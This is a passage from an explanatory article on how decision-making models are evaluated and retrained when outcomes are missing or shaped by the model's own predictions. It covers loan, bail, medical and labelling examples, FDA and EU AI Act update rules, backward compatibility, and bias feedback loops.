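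Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, narrows them by limiting how much hidden cases can differ from observed ones. The limit, Γ (gamma), applies to the odds of default, meaning the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. If Γ is 2, the odds for refused applicants can be at most twice, and at least half, the odds for approved applicants who look the same. In the loan example, the limits work out as follows:

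| Assumption about refused applicants | Default rate among all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 5% to 55% |
| Odds differ by a factor of 6 at most | 5.9% to 25% |
| Odds differ by a factor of 2 at most | 7.6% to 14.1% |
| Same odds as approved applicants | 10% |

The true odds are 1 to 9 for approved applicants and 6 to 9 for refused ones, a difference of a factor of 6. A bank that assumed a Γ of 2 would get a narrow range that excluded the truth, and would wrongly conclude that it could lend to everyone. It couldn't detect the mistake from its records, because Γ depends on the outcomes of refused applicants, which it has never seen. But the bank doesn't need to know Γ exactly. In this example, lending to everyone is safe only if Γ is below about 2.7, so the bank has to decide whether its officers are good enough at spotting bad risks to push Γ above that.

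*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) derives bounds for common measures of a model's performance, such as its false-positive rate. Developers can also use bounds to train a model. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), Valdrighi and colleagues use real outcomes for accepted cases and something close to the worst possible outcome for rejected ones. This limits how far their model can be from the one they would have trained if they had seen every outcome, and the limit tightens as the bounds get closer together.

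Sometimes a range is enough to show which of two algorithms is better. Liu and colleagues show how to detect some needlessly inaccurate algorithms, and then construct a single replacement that would make fewer errors for each of two groups without widening the gap in their approval rates. The replacement is better whatever the missing outcomes would have been, so a regulator wouldn't have to guess them.

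A randomised trial can also narrow the range. Suppose a bank randomly divides applicants into two groups of 1,000. In one group officers decide alone, and in the other they see a model's predictions. In each group, the model alone would have approved 700 people.

| Among the 700 the model would approve | Repaid | Defaulted | Refused by officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 470 | 30 | 200 |
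| Officers with predictions | 460 | 80 | 160 |

Because the groups were formed at random, the two sets of 700 should contain about the same number of good borrowers. So at least 470 of the 700 would repay and at least 80 would default, which leaves 150 whose outcomes are unknown, instead of 160. D'Amour uses this reasoning to explain how Ben-Michael and colleagues get narrower bounds than a comparison with the most lenient group alone would give. No method can narrow the bounds further without more assumptions about how people decide.

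### Finding the missing outcomes

Some missing outcomes are in someone else's records. A hospital may not know what happened to a patient who later got care elsewhere, but it could ask the other hospital. Mansouri ranks such cases by how much learning the outcome would narrow the range, relative to the cost of finding it. A case ranks high if its outcome is very uncertain under the chosen Γ and would greatly affect the model's loss.

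Mansouri tested this by hiding some of the known repayment outcomes in a set of loans. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in the recommended order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about losses above a fixed threshold, compared with 16% when the outcomes were chosen at random. If Γ is poorly chosen, the remaining range could still miss the true value.

An applicant who never got a loan has no repayment record. The bank can create some records by approving a few refused applicants at random. Suppose it lends to 50 of the 500 people its officer refused, and 20 of them default. That suggests a default rate of 40% among refused applicants, give or take about 14 percentage points. The rate for all 1,000 applicants would then be between about 18% and 32%, which is above the break-even rate. The bank would lose 70 units on the 50 loans but avoid a change that would lose 500.

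The choice has to be random. If the officer picked the 50 most promising people, the bank would learn little about the other 450 from their repayments. The bank must also give the people chosen ordinary loans, since people may be more likely to repay smaller ones. Valdrighi and colleagues cite a proof by Kilbertus and colleagues (2020) that a system learning from selective labels has to make some decisions at random to avoid making its bias worse.

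Outside lending, the harm from making decisions at random to learn their outcomes often falls on someone other than the decision-maker. A court can't release people at random if a judge believes they are dangerous. It might randomize cases where a judge could reasonably decide either way, but it would then learn only about those defendants. A child-welfare hotline could investigate a random sample of the calls its workers screen out, but this would put some families through an unnecessary investigation.

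### When acting on a warning makes it look wrong

Even when every case has a recorded outcome, the decision may have changed it. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients as likely to die, and 60 of them would die without treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and 20 die. If the treatment harmed nobody, it saved 40 lives. But anyone who compared the 100 warnings with the 20 deaths would count 80 false alarms, even though 40 of those warnings were correct and those patients survived because doctors acted on them.

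To score the warnings properly, the hospital would need to know what would have happened without treatment. Choosing whom to treat would also require knowing how treatment would change each patient's outcome. Imai and colleagues make this argument about bail. Two defendants who are equally likely to be rearrested if released without cash bail get the same risk score, even if requiring bail would prevent one from being rearrested and make no difference to the other. The *triage scores* they propose account for what would happen under each possible decision.

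In Utah, judges who hadn't seen the assessment gave cash bail to some of the people it would have released without cash bail. Among all the people the assessment would have released this way, the raw two-year rearrest rate was 14.0% for those given cash bail and 9.8% for those released without it. The judges may have picked out the riskier people, or bail may have increased the risk. Some of those given bail also spent part of the two years in jail, where they couldn't count as rearrested under the study's definition. We can't separate these effects using the two percentages alone.

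A decision can also make a mistaken prediction look right. If doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient because they expect no recovery, the patient's death appears to confirm their prediction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, because doctors had limited their treatment or another fatal condition had intervened.

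In earlier research, at least three experts had read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if life support had continued. Shen and colleagues trained some models only on patients with known outcomes and others partly on the experts' estimates. The probability error below is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome.

| Use of experts' estimates in training | Ranking (AUC), known outcomes | Probability error, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
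|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three models rank patients with known outcomes almost equally well, so a developer who checked only the AUC could have chosen any of them. But their predictions for patients with unknown outcomes differ widely. The model that didn't use the experts' judgments predicted much higher chances of recovery for those patients than the experts did. It was trained on a group in which 68% recovered, and the patients for whom doctors limit treatment are probably sicker.

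The model with the strongest expert influence did much worse than a constant guess of 68% for every patient with a known outcome, which would give a probability error of about 0.22. The model had become too pessimistic about nearly everyone, including patients who recovered.

Agreement with experts also doesn't prove that a model is accurate. The experts may share the pessimism of the doctors who limited treatment, and Shen and colleagues treat the experts' estimates as informed opinion, not as the truth. Using these estimates assumes that the experts are right on average about patients whose treatment was limited, which nobody can check directly. A hospital could partly test this assumption by asking the experts to judge patients whose treatment continued, without telling them the outcomes, but experts who do well on those patients might still be wrong about the sicker ones.

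### Outcomes that arrive after the model has changed

Some outcomes take years to observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a six-year randomised trial of data-driven student advising at Georgia State University, which found a rise of seven percentage points in graduation rates. A university that waited for such a result might have replaced its model several times before the trial ended. It could use an earlier measure instead, such as whether students pass their first-year courses, but only if that measure still predicted graduation under the new advising. Advisers who steered students towards easier courses might raise the pass rate without helping anyone graduate.

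An old trial can still provide some evidence about a new model. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) run the new model on the patients from the earlier trial, check whether its predictions would have been correct, and then calculate bounds on how those patients would have fared if their doctors had seen the new predictions.

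The bounds depend mainly on two assumptions. The first is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome for a patient than a wrong one would. The second is that doctors follow a model more readily for the kinds of patients on whom it performs better, so its correct predictions help those patients more and its wrong ones harm them more.

Trial data can disprove these assumptions but not prove them. If a trial included two models, researchers can compare outcomes among patients for whom one model was right and the other wrong. If these patients did better on average when their doctors saw the wrong prediction, the first assumption is false. So far, Zhang and colleagues have demonstrated the method only in a simulation based partly on real data.

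The method works best when researchers know the correct answer for every patient, and it requires that the prediction can't change that answer. Diagnosing pneumonia from an X-ray meets this requirement because the patient either had pneumonia or didn't when the hospital took the image. Predicting death doesn't meet it if the prediction could lead doctors to prevent the death.

### Cases with no agreed right answer

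Even a known outcome may be a poor test of a decision. In the loan example, lending to someone with a 10% chance of default is a sound decision, even if the borrower later defaults. Over 500 loans, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, but a manager reviewing one override has only one result to judge by. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) adds that scoring people by outcomes ignores what they knew and wanted when they decided. The alternative is to have experts specify the right choice in each case, but this could not be done credibly for the paper's own experiment.

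Sometimes people disagree about which outcome would count as success. *Artificial or intelligent?*, an article about using machine learning to select medical students, calls this the "criterion problem" and notes that there is no consensus on what makes a good doctor. Researchers have often used supervisors' ratings instead. A model trained on those ratings would predict which applicants supervisors will rate highly. Waiting longer or tracking down missing records wouldn't show whether the applicants had become good doctors.

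## Why do organisations leave the model unchanged even when they could correct it?

Many organisations find out how their decisions turned out. A bank knows which borrowers repaid, and a hospital eventually knows which suspicious scans showed cancer. They may still leave the model unchanged because nobody can match the results to the predictions, the model belongs to another company, or a change would need a regulator's approval. Staff may also have learned to work around the model's faults, which can be a good reason not to change it.

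### Records nobody can learn from

Before a developer can learn from an override, somebody has to match the prediction to the decision and the outcome. In a bank, the prediction may be in the scoring software, the decision in the application file and the outcome in the accounts system. If the scoring software overwrites old scores, nobody can later tell which score the loan officer saw.

For *FeedbackLogs*, Barker, Kallina and colleagues (2023) interviewed three people who work on machine-learning systems. One described a product team that used different information-management software from the technical team. Technical staff often didn't know why the company was comparing particular versions of a model, and they lost track of the versions. A team in that position would struggle to tell which version had made a prediction that somebody overrode.

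Developers also can't tell how to respond to overrides without knowing the reasons for them. Suppose loan officers override a model 100 times in a month, and the software records only that they did so. In 40 cases the applicant's income was mistyped, in 35 the officer knew that the applicant had just lost a job, and in 25 the officer thought the bank should support local shops. The typing errors call for better data entry. The lost jobs suggest adding a question to the application form, so that the model has the missing fact. The loans to shops reflect a view about the bank's aims, and a model retrained to copy them would no longer be predicting repayment.

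In Harris County, researchers had to go back to individual court records to find the reasons for unusual bail decisions. A short note made at the time of each decision would have taken less work, but it would not always be reliable, since a busy officer may pick whatever reason is listed first in the menu.

A usable record of one loan application might look like this:

| What to record | Example | Why it matters |
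|---|---|---|
| Prediction shown | 70% chance of repayment | Shows what the officer was responding to |
| Model version | 4.2 | Separates the old model's errors from the new one's |
| Decision | Refused | Shows whether there was an override |
| Reason | Applicant lost job last week | Helps the developer choose a remedy |
| Outcome | None, because there was no loan | Stops anyone from counting a missing result as a success or failure |

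The recorded prediction has to be the one that appeared on the screen. After the software fault at the Allegheny hotline, anyone who kept only scores recalculated from corrected data would have thought workers were overriding predictions they had never seen. The model version also matters because models change during long follow-ups, as the German mammography models did.

Barker and colleagues propose the FeedbackLog, a document that records the feedback a team receives on its model and how the team responds. The log starts by describing the data, the model and the performance measures. Each entry then records whom the developers consulted and why, what they showed those people, what feedback they received, which changes they considered and what effect those changes had. A final summary describes the model after all the changes. Developers who decide against a change should record why, so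 they have to justify leaving the model unchanged.

In a demonstration, a hypothetical assessor required an image-recognition model to identify at least 50% of a set of deliberately difficult vehicle pictures correctly. The model scored 34%. No single change was enough, but a larger model trained on altered images reached 55%, and the log records how the developers achieved this.

A FeedbackLog covers a round of consultation, such as a meeting with clinicians, so a hospital would still need records of individual cases to see where its doctors and the model disagree. Two of the three interviewees also thought chasing colleagues for their entries could be a nuisance. Barker and colleagues collected opinions and examples but did not test whether teams that keep these logs end up with better models.

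### The supplier has the model and the customer has the results

A public body can hire a company to build and manage a model while keeping the decisions in-house. According to Preece and colleagues, the company manages the data and brings expertise that the public body may lack, but the public body may give up some of the data's value. The arrangement also separates the people who can change the model from the people who see what happens in each case. Unless the contract requires it, the public body doesn't have to send outcomes back to the company, and the company doesn't have to use them.

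A supplier may also have a good reason not to train its model on the results. If the company behind the German breast-screening system had trained it on the study's data, those data would have been harder to use as a fair test of the system.

Privacy law can also stop customers from sharing outcomes with the model's supplier. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of personal data for new purposes and gives health data extra protection. A hospital that collected biopsy results to treat its patients needs a legal basis for sending them to a supplier that wants to improve its product. Removing names doesn't fully solve the problem, because the records must keep an identifier that lets the supplier match each result to the original scan.

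Correcting the model can also cost an organisation more than it gains, even when the total benefit to the model's users exceeds the cost. Suppose 40 hospitals use the same model, and one of them could spend €50,000 matching its scans to later diagnoses. If the improved model then saved each hospital €5,000, together they would save €200,000, but the one that did the work would be €45,000 worse off. The supplier could pay for the work instead if it expected to earn the money back. That is harder when customers choose models by their published accuracy, which may not reflect a reduction in pipeline loss.

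A shared model is also harder to correct. Overrides at one hospital may reflect its own scanners or patients, so a change that helps there could make predictions worse at the other 39. The supplier could give each hospital its own version, but would then have 40 models to test and maintain.

### Medical devices that regulators expected to stay the same

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). This makes sense for an artificial hip but suits a model less well, because retraining can alter the model's predictions for every patient. Most AI devices in the US reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Changing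 the device later can require another submission, so the manufacturer must decide whether an improvement is worth the expense and delay.

The FDA proposed a way around this in 2019, and Congress put it into law in 2022. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its current guidance for AI devices, recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their effects. The guidance isn't binding, and plans are optional.

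FDA slides from January 2025, which explain the previous version of the guidance, give the example of an imaging system that highlights possibly cancerous tissue with the help of a drug that comes in the same package. Its plan lets the manufacturer make detection faster, as long as the system's sensitivity and specificity (the shares of diseased and healthy tissue it identifies correctly) stay above a set level. The manufacturer retrains the model and makes it 20% faster with equivalent performance, so it only has to document the change. It then wants to release a version for a different dose of the drug. The plan doesn't cover this, so the manufacturer needs a new submission.

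A plan could also let a manufacturer retrain the model on outcomes. The slides list retraining on new data as a suitable change, if the data come from the same kinds of patients and images as before. But the manufacturer should say in advance how it will collect the data, establish the right answers and keep test cases separate. A company with no access to its customers' outcomes will have trouble writing that part of the plan. A manufacturer also can't simply add a new kind of change when staff overrides reveal an unexpected problem, because amending the plan generally requires another submission.

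Few manufacturers have used these plans. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports their view that this may be a missed opportunity and that "unidentified barriers" remain. The FDA's first final guidance on plans for AI devices appeared only in December 2024, which probably explains some of the low uptake. Still, if the approval process were the main reason manufacturers left models unchanged, more of them would probably have asked for a way around it.

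Organisations may have little evidence to retrain on. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness (reported in HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices*, 2026). Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices in use, according to the Congressional Research Service.

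Medical device rules can't explain every case where a model is left unchanged. They don't cover bail scores or loan models, and US law exempts some software that gives doctors recommendations, if the doctors can independently review the basis for them.

### Planned learning under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of uses. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, including many that assess people's creditworthiness. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline (updated 2026).

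Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale or into use. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider (usually the developer) did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage, says that a change of operating system or software architecture, for example, may affect compliance.

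Some systems adjust themselves automatically as new data arrive. Under Article 43, these changes are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Periodic retraining by developers can also avoid a new assessment, because the definition of substantial modification excludes planned changes. A bank that planned from the start to retrain its credit model every year on new repayments should therefore be able to do so without a new assessment, as long as each version stays within the plan. Unplanned retraining is riskier for the bank, since somebody has to decide whether it affects compliance.

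The American and European rules both make it easiest to fix problems the developer foresaw. This is a weakness in correcting mistakes, because overrides are most informative when they reveal problems nobody foresaw. The EU's burden is lighter than the FDA's for many high-risk uses, including credit scoring, because the provider carries out the assessment itself.

The Act may also discourage customers from correcting a model themselves. Under Article 25, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. A hospital that retrained a purchased model on its own outcomes might therefore become responsible for much more than its own use of the model.

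Monitoring after sale could bring some of the missing results back to the developer. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data, which customers may supply, on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. The purpose is to check that the system still complies with the Act, so a provider could meet the requirement without ever using the data to improve the model.

### A better model can lead to worse decisions

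Keeping a model unchanged can help the people who use it. After a year with a model, a doctor may have learned which of its predictions to trust. An update can make the model more accurate overall and still introduce errors in the predictions the doctor has learned to trust.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with an online game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Paid workers decided whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the game work out the correct answer, but this earned them nothing.

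Marvin began with an accuracy of 80%, so a player who accepted everything would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object on average. To make money, players had to learn where Marvin went wrong. For example, it might fail on every blue square, and players could discover this because they saw the result of each decision.

Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of players, the update removed some errors and added none, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. These players did better than they would have with the old model. For another group, the update also introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right. These players did worse than people who kept the 80% model, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

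The payments in the game help explain why. A player who knew exactly where Marvin failed would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of only 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects. Accepting one new error cost 16 cents, more than the entire gain. A larger improvement or a smaller penalty would have made even a disruptive update more worthwhile. The disruption was also partly temporary, since performance stabilised again as players learned.

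The players learned quickly because the game showed them every result. A radiologist who has to wait two years to hear about missed cancers could take much longer to notice that a model had started making different errors. But a radiologist who never heard about missed cancers wouldn't have learned the old model's errors well either, and so would have less to lose from an update. The argument for leaving a model alone is therefore strongest where people have had good feedback on the old model and will get little on the new one.

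### Updating without surprises

Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as a share of the old model's correct answers:

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

In one published example, a doctor uses a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is 95% accurate, and she has learned to trust it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the new model makes errors on elderly patients. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, and all 20 of the new model's errors are on patients the old model got right. Compatibility, the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also gets right, is then 930/950, or about 98%. Despite this high score, the doctor has no reason to expect any of the 20 errors. The score needs to be broken down by the kinds of case in which people rely on the model.

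Ordinary retraining can improve a model's overall performance while making it wrong on many cases the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues compared models trained on 200 cases with replacements trained on 5,000. For one type of model predicting deaths in hospital, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the replacement was right on only 40% of the cases the original had got right. That share ranged from 53% to 76% in the other five comparisons, which included predictions of reoffending and credit risk. Few organisations would put a model trained on 200 cases into use, so updates to established models may be less disruptive than this.

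Developers can also train for compatibility by adding an extra penalty for new errors:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

If λ is 1, the loss on those cases counts twice. Raising λ makes the new model less likely to spoil an answer that people have learned to trust. In the experiments, developers could usually gain some compatibility with little drop in performance, but very high compatibility made the model noticeably worse. A simpler approach is to train the new model to imitate the old one, but this also preserves the old model's mistakes.

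An unchanged model can still start to make different errors. If a hospital buys new scanners, their images may differ from those the model learned from, and it may start to make mistakes on the kinds of patients it used to get right. The doctors' knowledge of its weak points would then be out of date.

Whether to update a model depends partly on how long the new one will be in use. Suppose an update would prevent 20 wrong decisions a month, but staff would make 100 extra errors while getting used to it. The update would take five months to prevent as many errors as it caused. If the old model is also getting worse, so that the update prevents 20 errors in the first month, 25 in the second, 30 in the third and so on, it would reach that point during the fourth month. An organisation that retrains carelessly may lose these gains, because the old model has influenced its records.

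Staff will adapt faster if they know what has changed. In Dabek and colleagues' study, 70% of the devices with a plan for telling users about updates relied at least partly on revised labels or instructions, and 33% used a notice in the software. A doctor who doesn't reread the instructions might keep trusting the model's predictions for elderly patients long after an update has made those predictions the ones to check.

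## What happens when a model is retrained on decisions it has influenced?

Retraining can make a model worse if developers treat the final decisions as the right answers, because the old model helped produce those decisions. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the model was right about 800. The decision-maker's overrides corrected 60 errors and changed 90 right answers to wrong ones, so 770 final decisions were right. A new model that reproduced those decisions exactly would be 77% accurate, compared with 80% for the old one.

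They wouldn't notice the drop if they also used the final decisions to test the models. The old model's predictions matched 850 of those decisions, so it would appear 85% accurate, and the new one would appear perfect. In both scores, the 140 wrong predictions that the decision-maker had accepted would count as correct.

The same procedure would have helped if the overrides had been better. For example, if the decision-maker had corrected 90 errors and changed 60 right answers to wrong ones, the new model would have been 83% accurate.

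### Improvement, decline and stable points

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) examines what happens when a company repeatedly retrains a model on decisions that earlier versions influenced. In one example, a healthcare company that can't afford to check every diagnosis trains each new model on the diagnoses doctors made with the help of the previous one. The model doesn't affect the patients' illnesses, so only the recorded diagnoses change.

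Their theory uses a *collaborative characteristic function*, which gives the average quality of people's decisions for each level of model quality:

quality of assisted decisions = quality of the model + δ

Here δ (delta) is what people add. It can be negative and can differ from one model to the next. If the next model imitates the decisions perfectly, it will be exactly as good as those decisions, and the calculation repeats from that level.

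On a graph with model quality along the bottom and decision quality up the side, a 45-degree line marks where the two are equal. Where the function lies above the line, people improve on the model, so the next model is better, and where it lies below, the next model is worse. The function meets the line at what Sühr and colleagues call a *stable point*, where δ is zero and retraining changes nothing.

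Suppose two clinics start with the same model, which is right in 80% of cases. At clinic A, the doctors' changes raise accuracy halfway to 90%, so the final decisions are right in 85% of cases. At clinic B, the doctors' changes lower accuracy halfway to 60%, so the final decisions are right in 70% of cases.

| | A: model | A: decisions | B: model | B: decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 80% | 85% | 80% | 70% |
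| Round 2 | 85% | 87.5% | 70% | 65% |
| Round 3 | 87.5% | 88.8% | 65% | 62.5% |

Clinic A is moving toward a stable 90% and clinic B toward a stable 60%. At both clinics, each new model agrees perfectly with the decisions in its training data, so the company can't use this agreement to tell which clinic is improving.

Sühr and colleagues proved that quality never falls from one round to the next if people never make the model's answers worse on average, and never rises if people never make them better. Either way, the process reaches a stable point after enough rounds.

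A function that lies partly above the line and partly below it can have several stable points, and the first model's accuracy then determines which one is reached. In a third hypothetical clinic, any gap between the model's accuracy and 75% doubles each round until accuracy reaches 60% or 90%. A first model that is 77% accurate leads to decisions that are 79%, 83% and then 90% accurate, while one that is 73% accurate leads to decisions that are 71%, 67% and then 60% accurate.

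In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI tended to gain performance when the people were better than the AI and to lose it when the AI was better. If that pattern held, retraining on assisted decisions would improve a weak model and make a strong one worse. The model's performance would settle somewhere near that of the people, though a particular hospital could easily be an exception.

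Perfect imitation is also unrealistic. If doctors add three points of accuracy in each round and the next model loses four in imitating them, accuracy falls by a point per round, even though the doctors improve on the predictions of every model they use.

### Packing knapsacks with a model's help

To estimate part of this function, Sühr and colleagues recruited 1,408 people in the UK to solve *knapsack problems* online. Each problem listed 18 items with weights and values, and participants had three minutes to choose the most valuable set within a weight limit. A computer can find the best answer, so the researchers could score each submission as a percentage of the best possible value. They analysed results from 1,289 participants after excluding people who had reloaded the page or used the back button.

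Some participants saw a suggested solution from one of six models of different quality.

| Model | Average score of the model | Average score of participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.9% |
| Weakest | 72% | 89.4% |
| Strongest | 92% | 92.6% |

People who used the weakest model outperformed it by more than 17 points. They did slightly worse than people who had no model, though that difference could be due to chance. People who used the strongest model outperformed it by only about half a point, which could also be due to chance, so Sühr and colleagues treat 92% as a stable point.

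A straight line between the weakest and strongest models gives a rough estimate of how scores would change from round to round. A company that started with the weakest model would get answers scoring 89.4% in the first round and about 92.2% in the second, and later rounds would add little.

The screen showed the values of the participant's solution and the model's, so anyone could have submitted the one with the higher value. Participants sometimes submitted the lower one, and they lost more value by doing so when the model was better. Always submitting the higher one would have raised the stable point.

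Paying for better answers made no detectable difference. Participants averaged 89.7% with no bonus, and between 88.6% and 90% with bonuses of 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70%. However, the bonus varied only for people working without a model, so money might still affect how carefully people check a model's advice.

The experiment's main limitation is that it never ran the feedback loop. All six models were trained on optimal solutions, and no participant saw a model trained on other participants' answers. Sühr and colleagues did train such models afterwards, as a check, and found that their quality varied even more than that of the six in the experiment. Since people's answers averaged around 90%, some of these models must have been much worse than the answers they were trained on. In a real loop, such losses could cancel out all the improvements people make.

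The task also made bad advice unusually easy to spot, because a number on the screen showed which option was better. A radiologist choosing between two diagnoses has no such number.

### Poorer answers in the training data

Suggestions can lower the quality of experts' answers without the experts noticing. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied 18 clinicians, most of them still in medical school. The clinicians marked the medical terms in doctors' notes and matched each one to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. Developers use labels like these to train software that reads medical notes.

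In the first stage, software suggested ten labels for each term a clinician marked. For one group, the researchers removed the correct label from the list for a quarter of the less obvious terms. These clinicians searched the full vocabulary for 73% of the affected terms, compared with 82% of the terms for which the software normally failed. They apparently expected the right label to be on the list, and sometimes chose a label that was close but wrong. On average they found and correctly labelled 53% of the affected terms, while the other groups managed 76%.

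In the second stage, some clinicians received notes in which the software had already labelled the easier terms. They marked a median of 58% of the remaining terms, compared with 74% for clinicians who started with unmarked notes. Yet everyone who had this help said it made the remaining terms easier to label. Ten clinicians also let the software label a patient's persistent cough as "persistence", a concept meaning mental perseverance.

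These omissions matter if developers retrain the software on the notes. Going by the median figures, clinicians would leave 42 of every 100 terms the software had missed unmarked, instead of 26. Retraining would treat each unmarked term as correctly left unmarked, so the new data would be least accurate for the kinds of terms the software already misses.

The suggestions had benefits too. In the first stage, clinicians who saw the normal lists took half as long to label a term as those who saw none, and were at least as accurate. A hospital that only wanted labelled notes could reasonably use the suggestions. Each group had only three to seven people, and Levy and colleagues did not retrain the software on the results.

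In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) retrained a model on answers people had given after seeing its suggestions. They asked 21 students to judge whether tweets supported, opposed or merely mentioned the government's Covid-19 measures, or were unrelated to them. One group saw no suggestions. The other two began with suggestions from the same model, trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts. In the second round, one of these groups kept that model, while each student in the other got a version retrained on their own answers.

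| Suggestions | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 68% |
| Same model in both rounds | 90% | 92% |
| Retrained model in round 2 | 84% | 82% |

Over both rounds, students with the fixed model were 91% accurate and those in the retraining group were 83% accurate. But most of that gap existed before any retraining, when both groups had the same model, so it is weak evidence of the effect of retraining.

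The test was also easy, because the students had few bad suggestions to resist. The researchers measured accuracy on tweets drawn from the 200 that experts had labelled for the model. The fixed model suggested the expert's answer for 97% of these tweets, compared with 68% for tweets held back from its training.

One student in the retraining group accepted almost every suggestion, spending less than a second on each. Beck and colleagues removed that student's answers from their data. A company that automatically retrained its model on its staff's decisions might leave such answers in.

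### How a bias grows

A model's labels can make a dataset less balanced even if the model is as accurate as possible. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photos of women in healthcare that don't show whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse. If two-thirds of the women are nurses, the most accurate model will label all of them as nurses.

A dataset starts with 300 correctly labelled photos, of which 200 (67%) show nurses. If the model labels another 300 photos as nurses, the dataset has 500 photos labelled as nurses out of 600 (83%). After it labels 300 more the same way, the dataset has 800 out of 900 (89%).

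A model that labelled a random two-thirds of the photos "nurse" would keep the original balance, but it would be right only 56% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3). A model that always answered "nurse" would be right 67% of the time, so developers who care only about accuracy will choose it, even though it makes the imbalance grow.

Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on this growth. Suppose each model's predictions differ from the balance of its training data by at most δ, and more data doesn't increase that difference. If people supply m new labels in each round and the model supplies k, the total drift from the original balance is at most:

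(m + k) / m × δ

The limit is 2δ if people supply half the new labels and 5δ if they supply a fifth.

They tested this on photos of activities, such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women, so δ was about 20 points. The formula then allows a drift of at least 40 points, which gives no protection because a share of 70% can't rise by more than 30. After 16 rounds, the models labelled 95% of the people as women when they had supplied half of the new labels, and 97% when they had supplied four-fifths. In activities where most people were men, the bias grew towards men.

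Feedback did little harm when the first model closely matched the data. In a set of pictures that was half dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds. Overall accuracy meanwhile improved because the dataset was growing, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed this small drift.

Nobody reviewed the model's labels in these experiments. When a person has the last word, the predictions they accept without thought have the same role as the model's labels, and only the cases they judge independently count towards m. If a loan officer independently judges a random 5% of cases and accepts the model's prediction in the rest, the limit rises to 20δ.

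### Predictions that change the outcome

Training on outcomes instead of decisions avoids copying people's mistakes, but it creates another problem if the prediction changes the outcome, an effect researchers call *performative prediction*. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how this effect can make a harmful model look good.

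In one example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones.

With some invented numbers, the number of patients alive after six months might change like this:

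| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 alive | 70 alive |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 50 alive | 30 alive |
| All 200 patients | 120 alive | 100 alive |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

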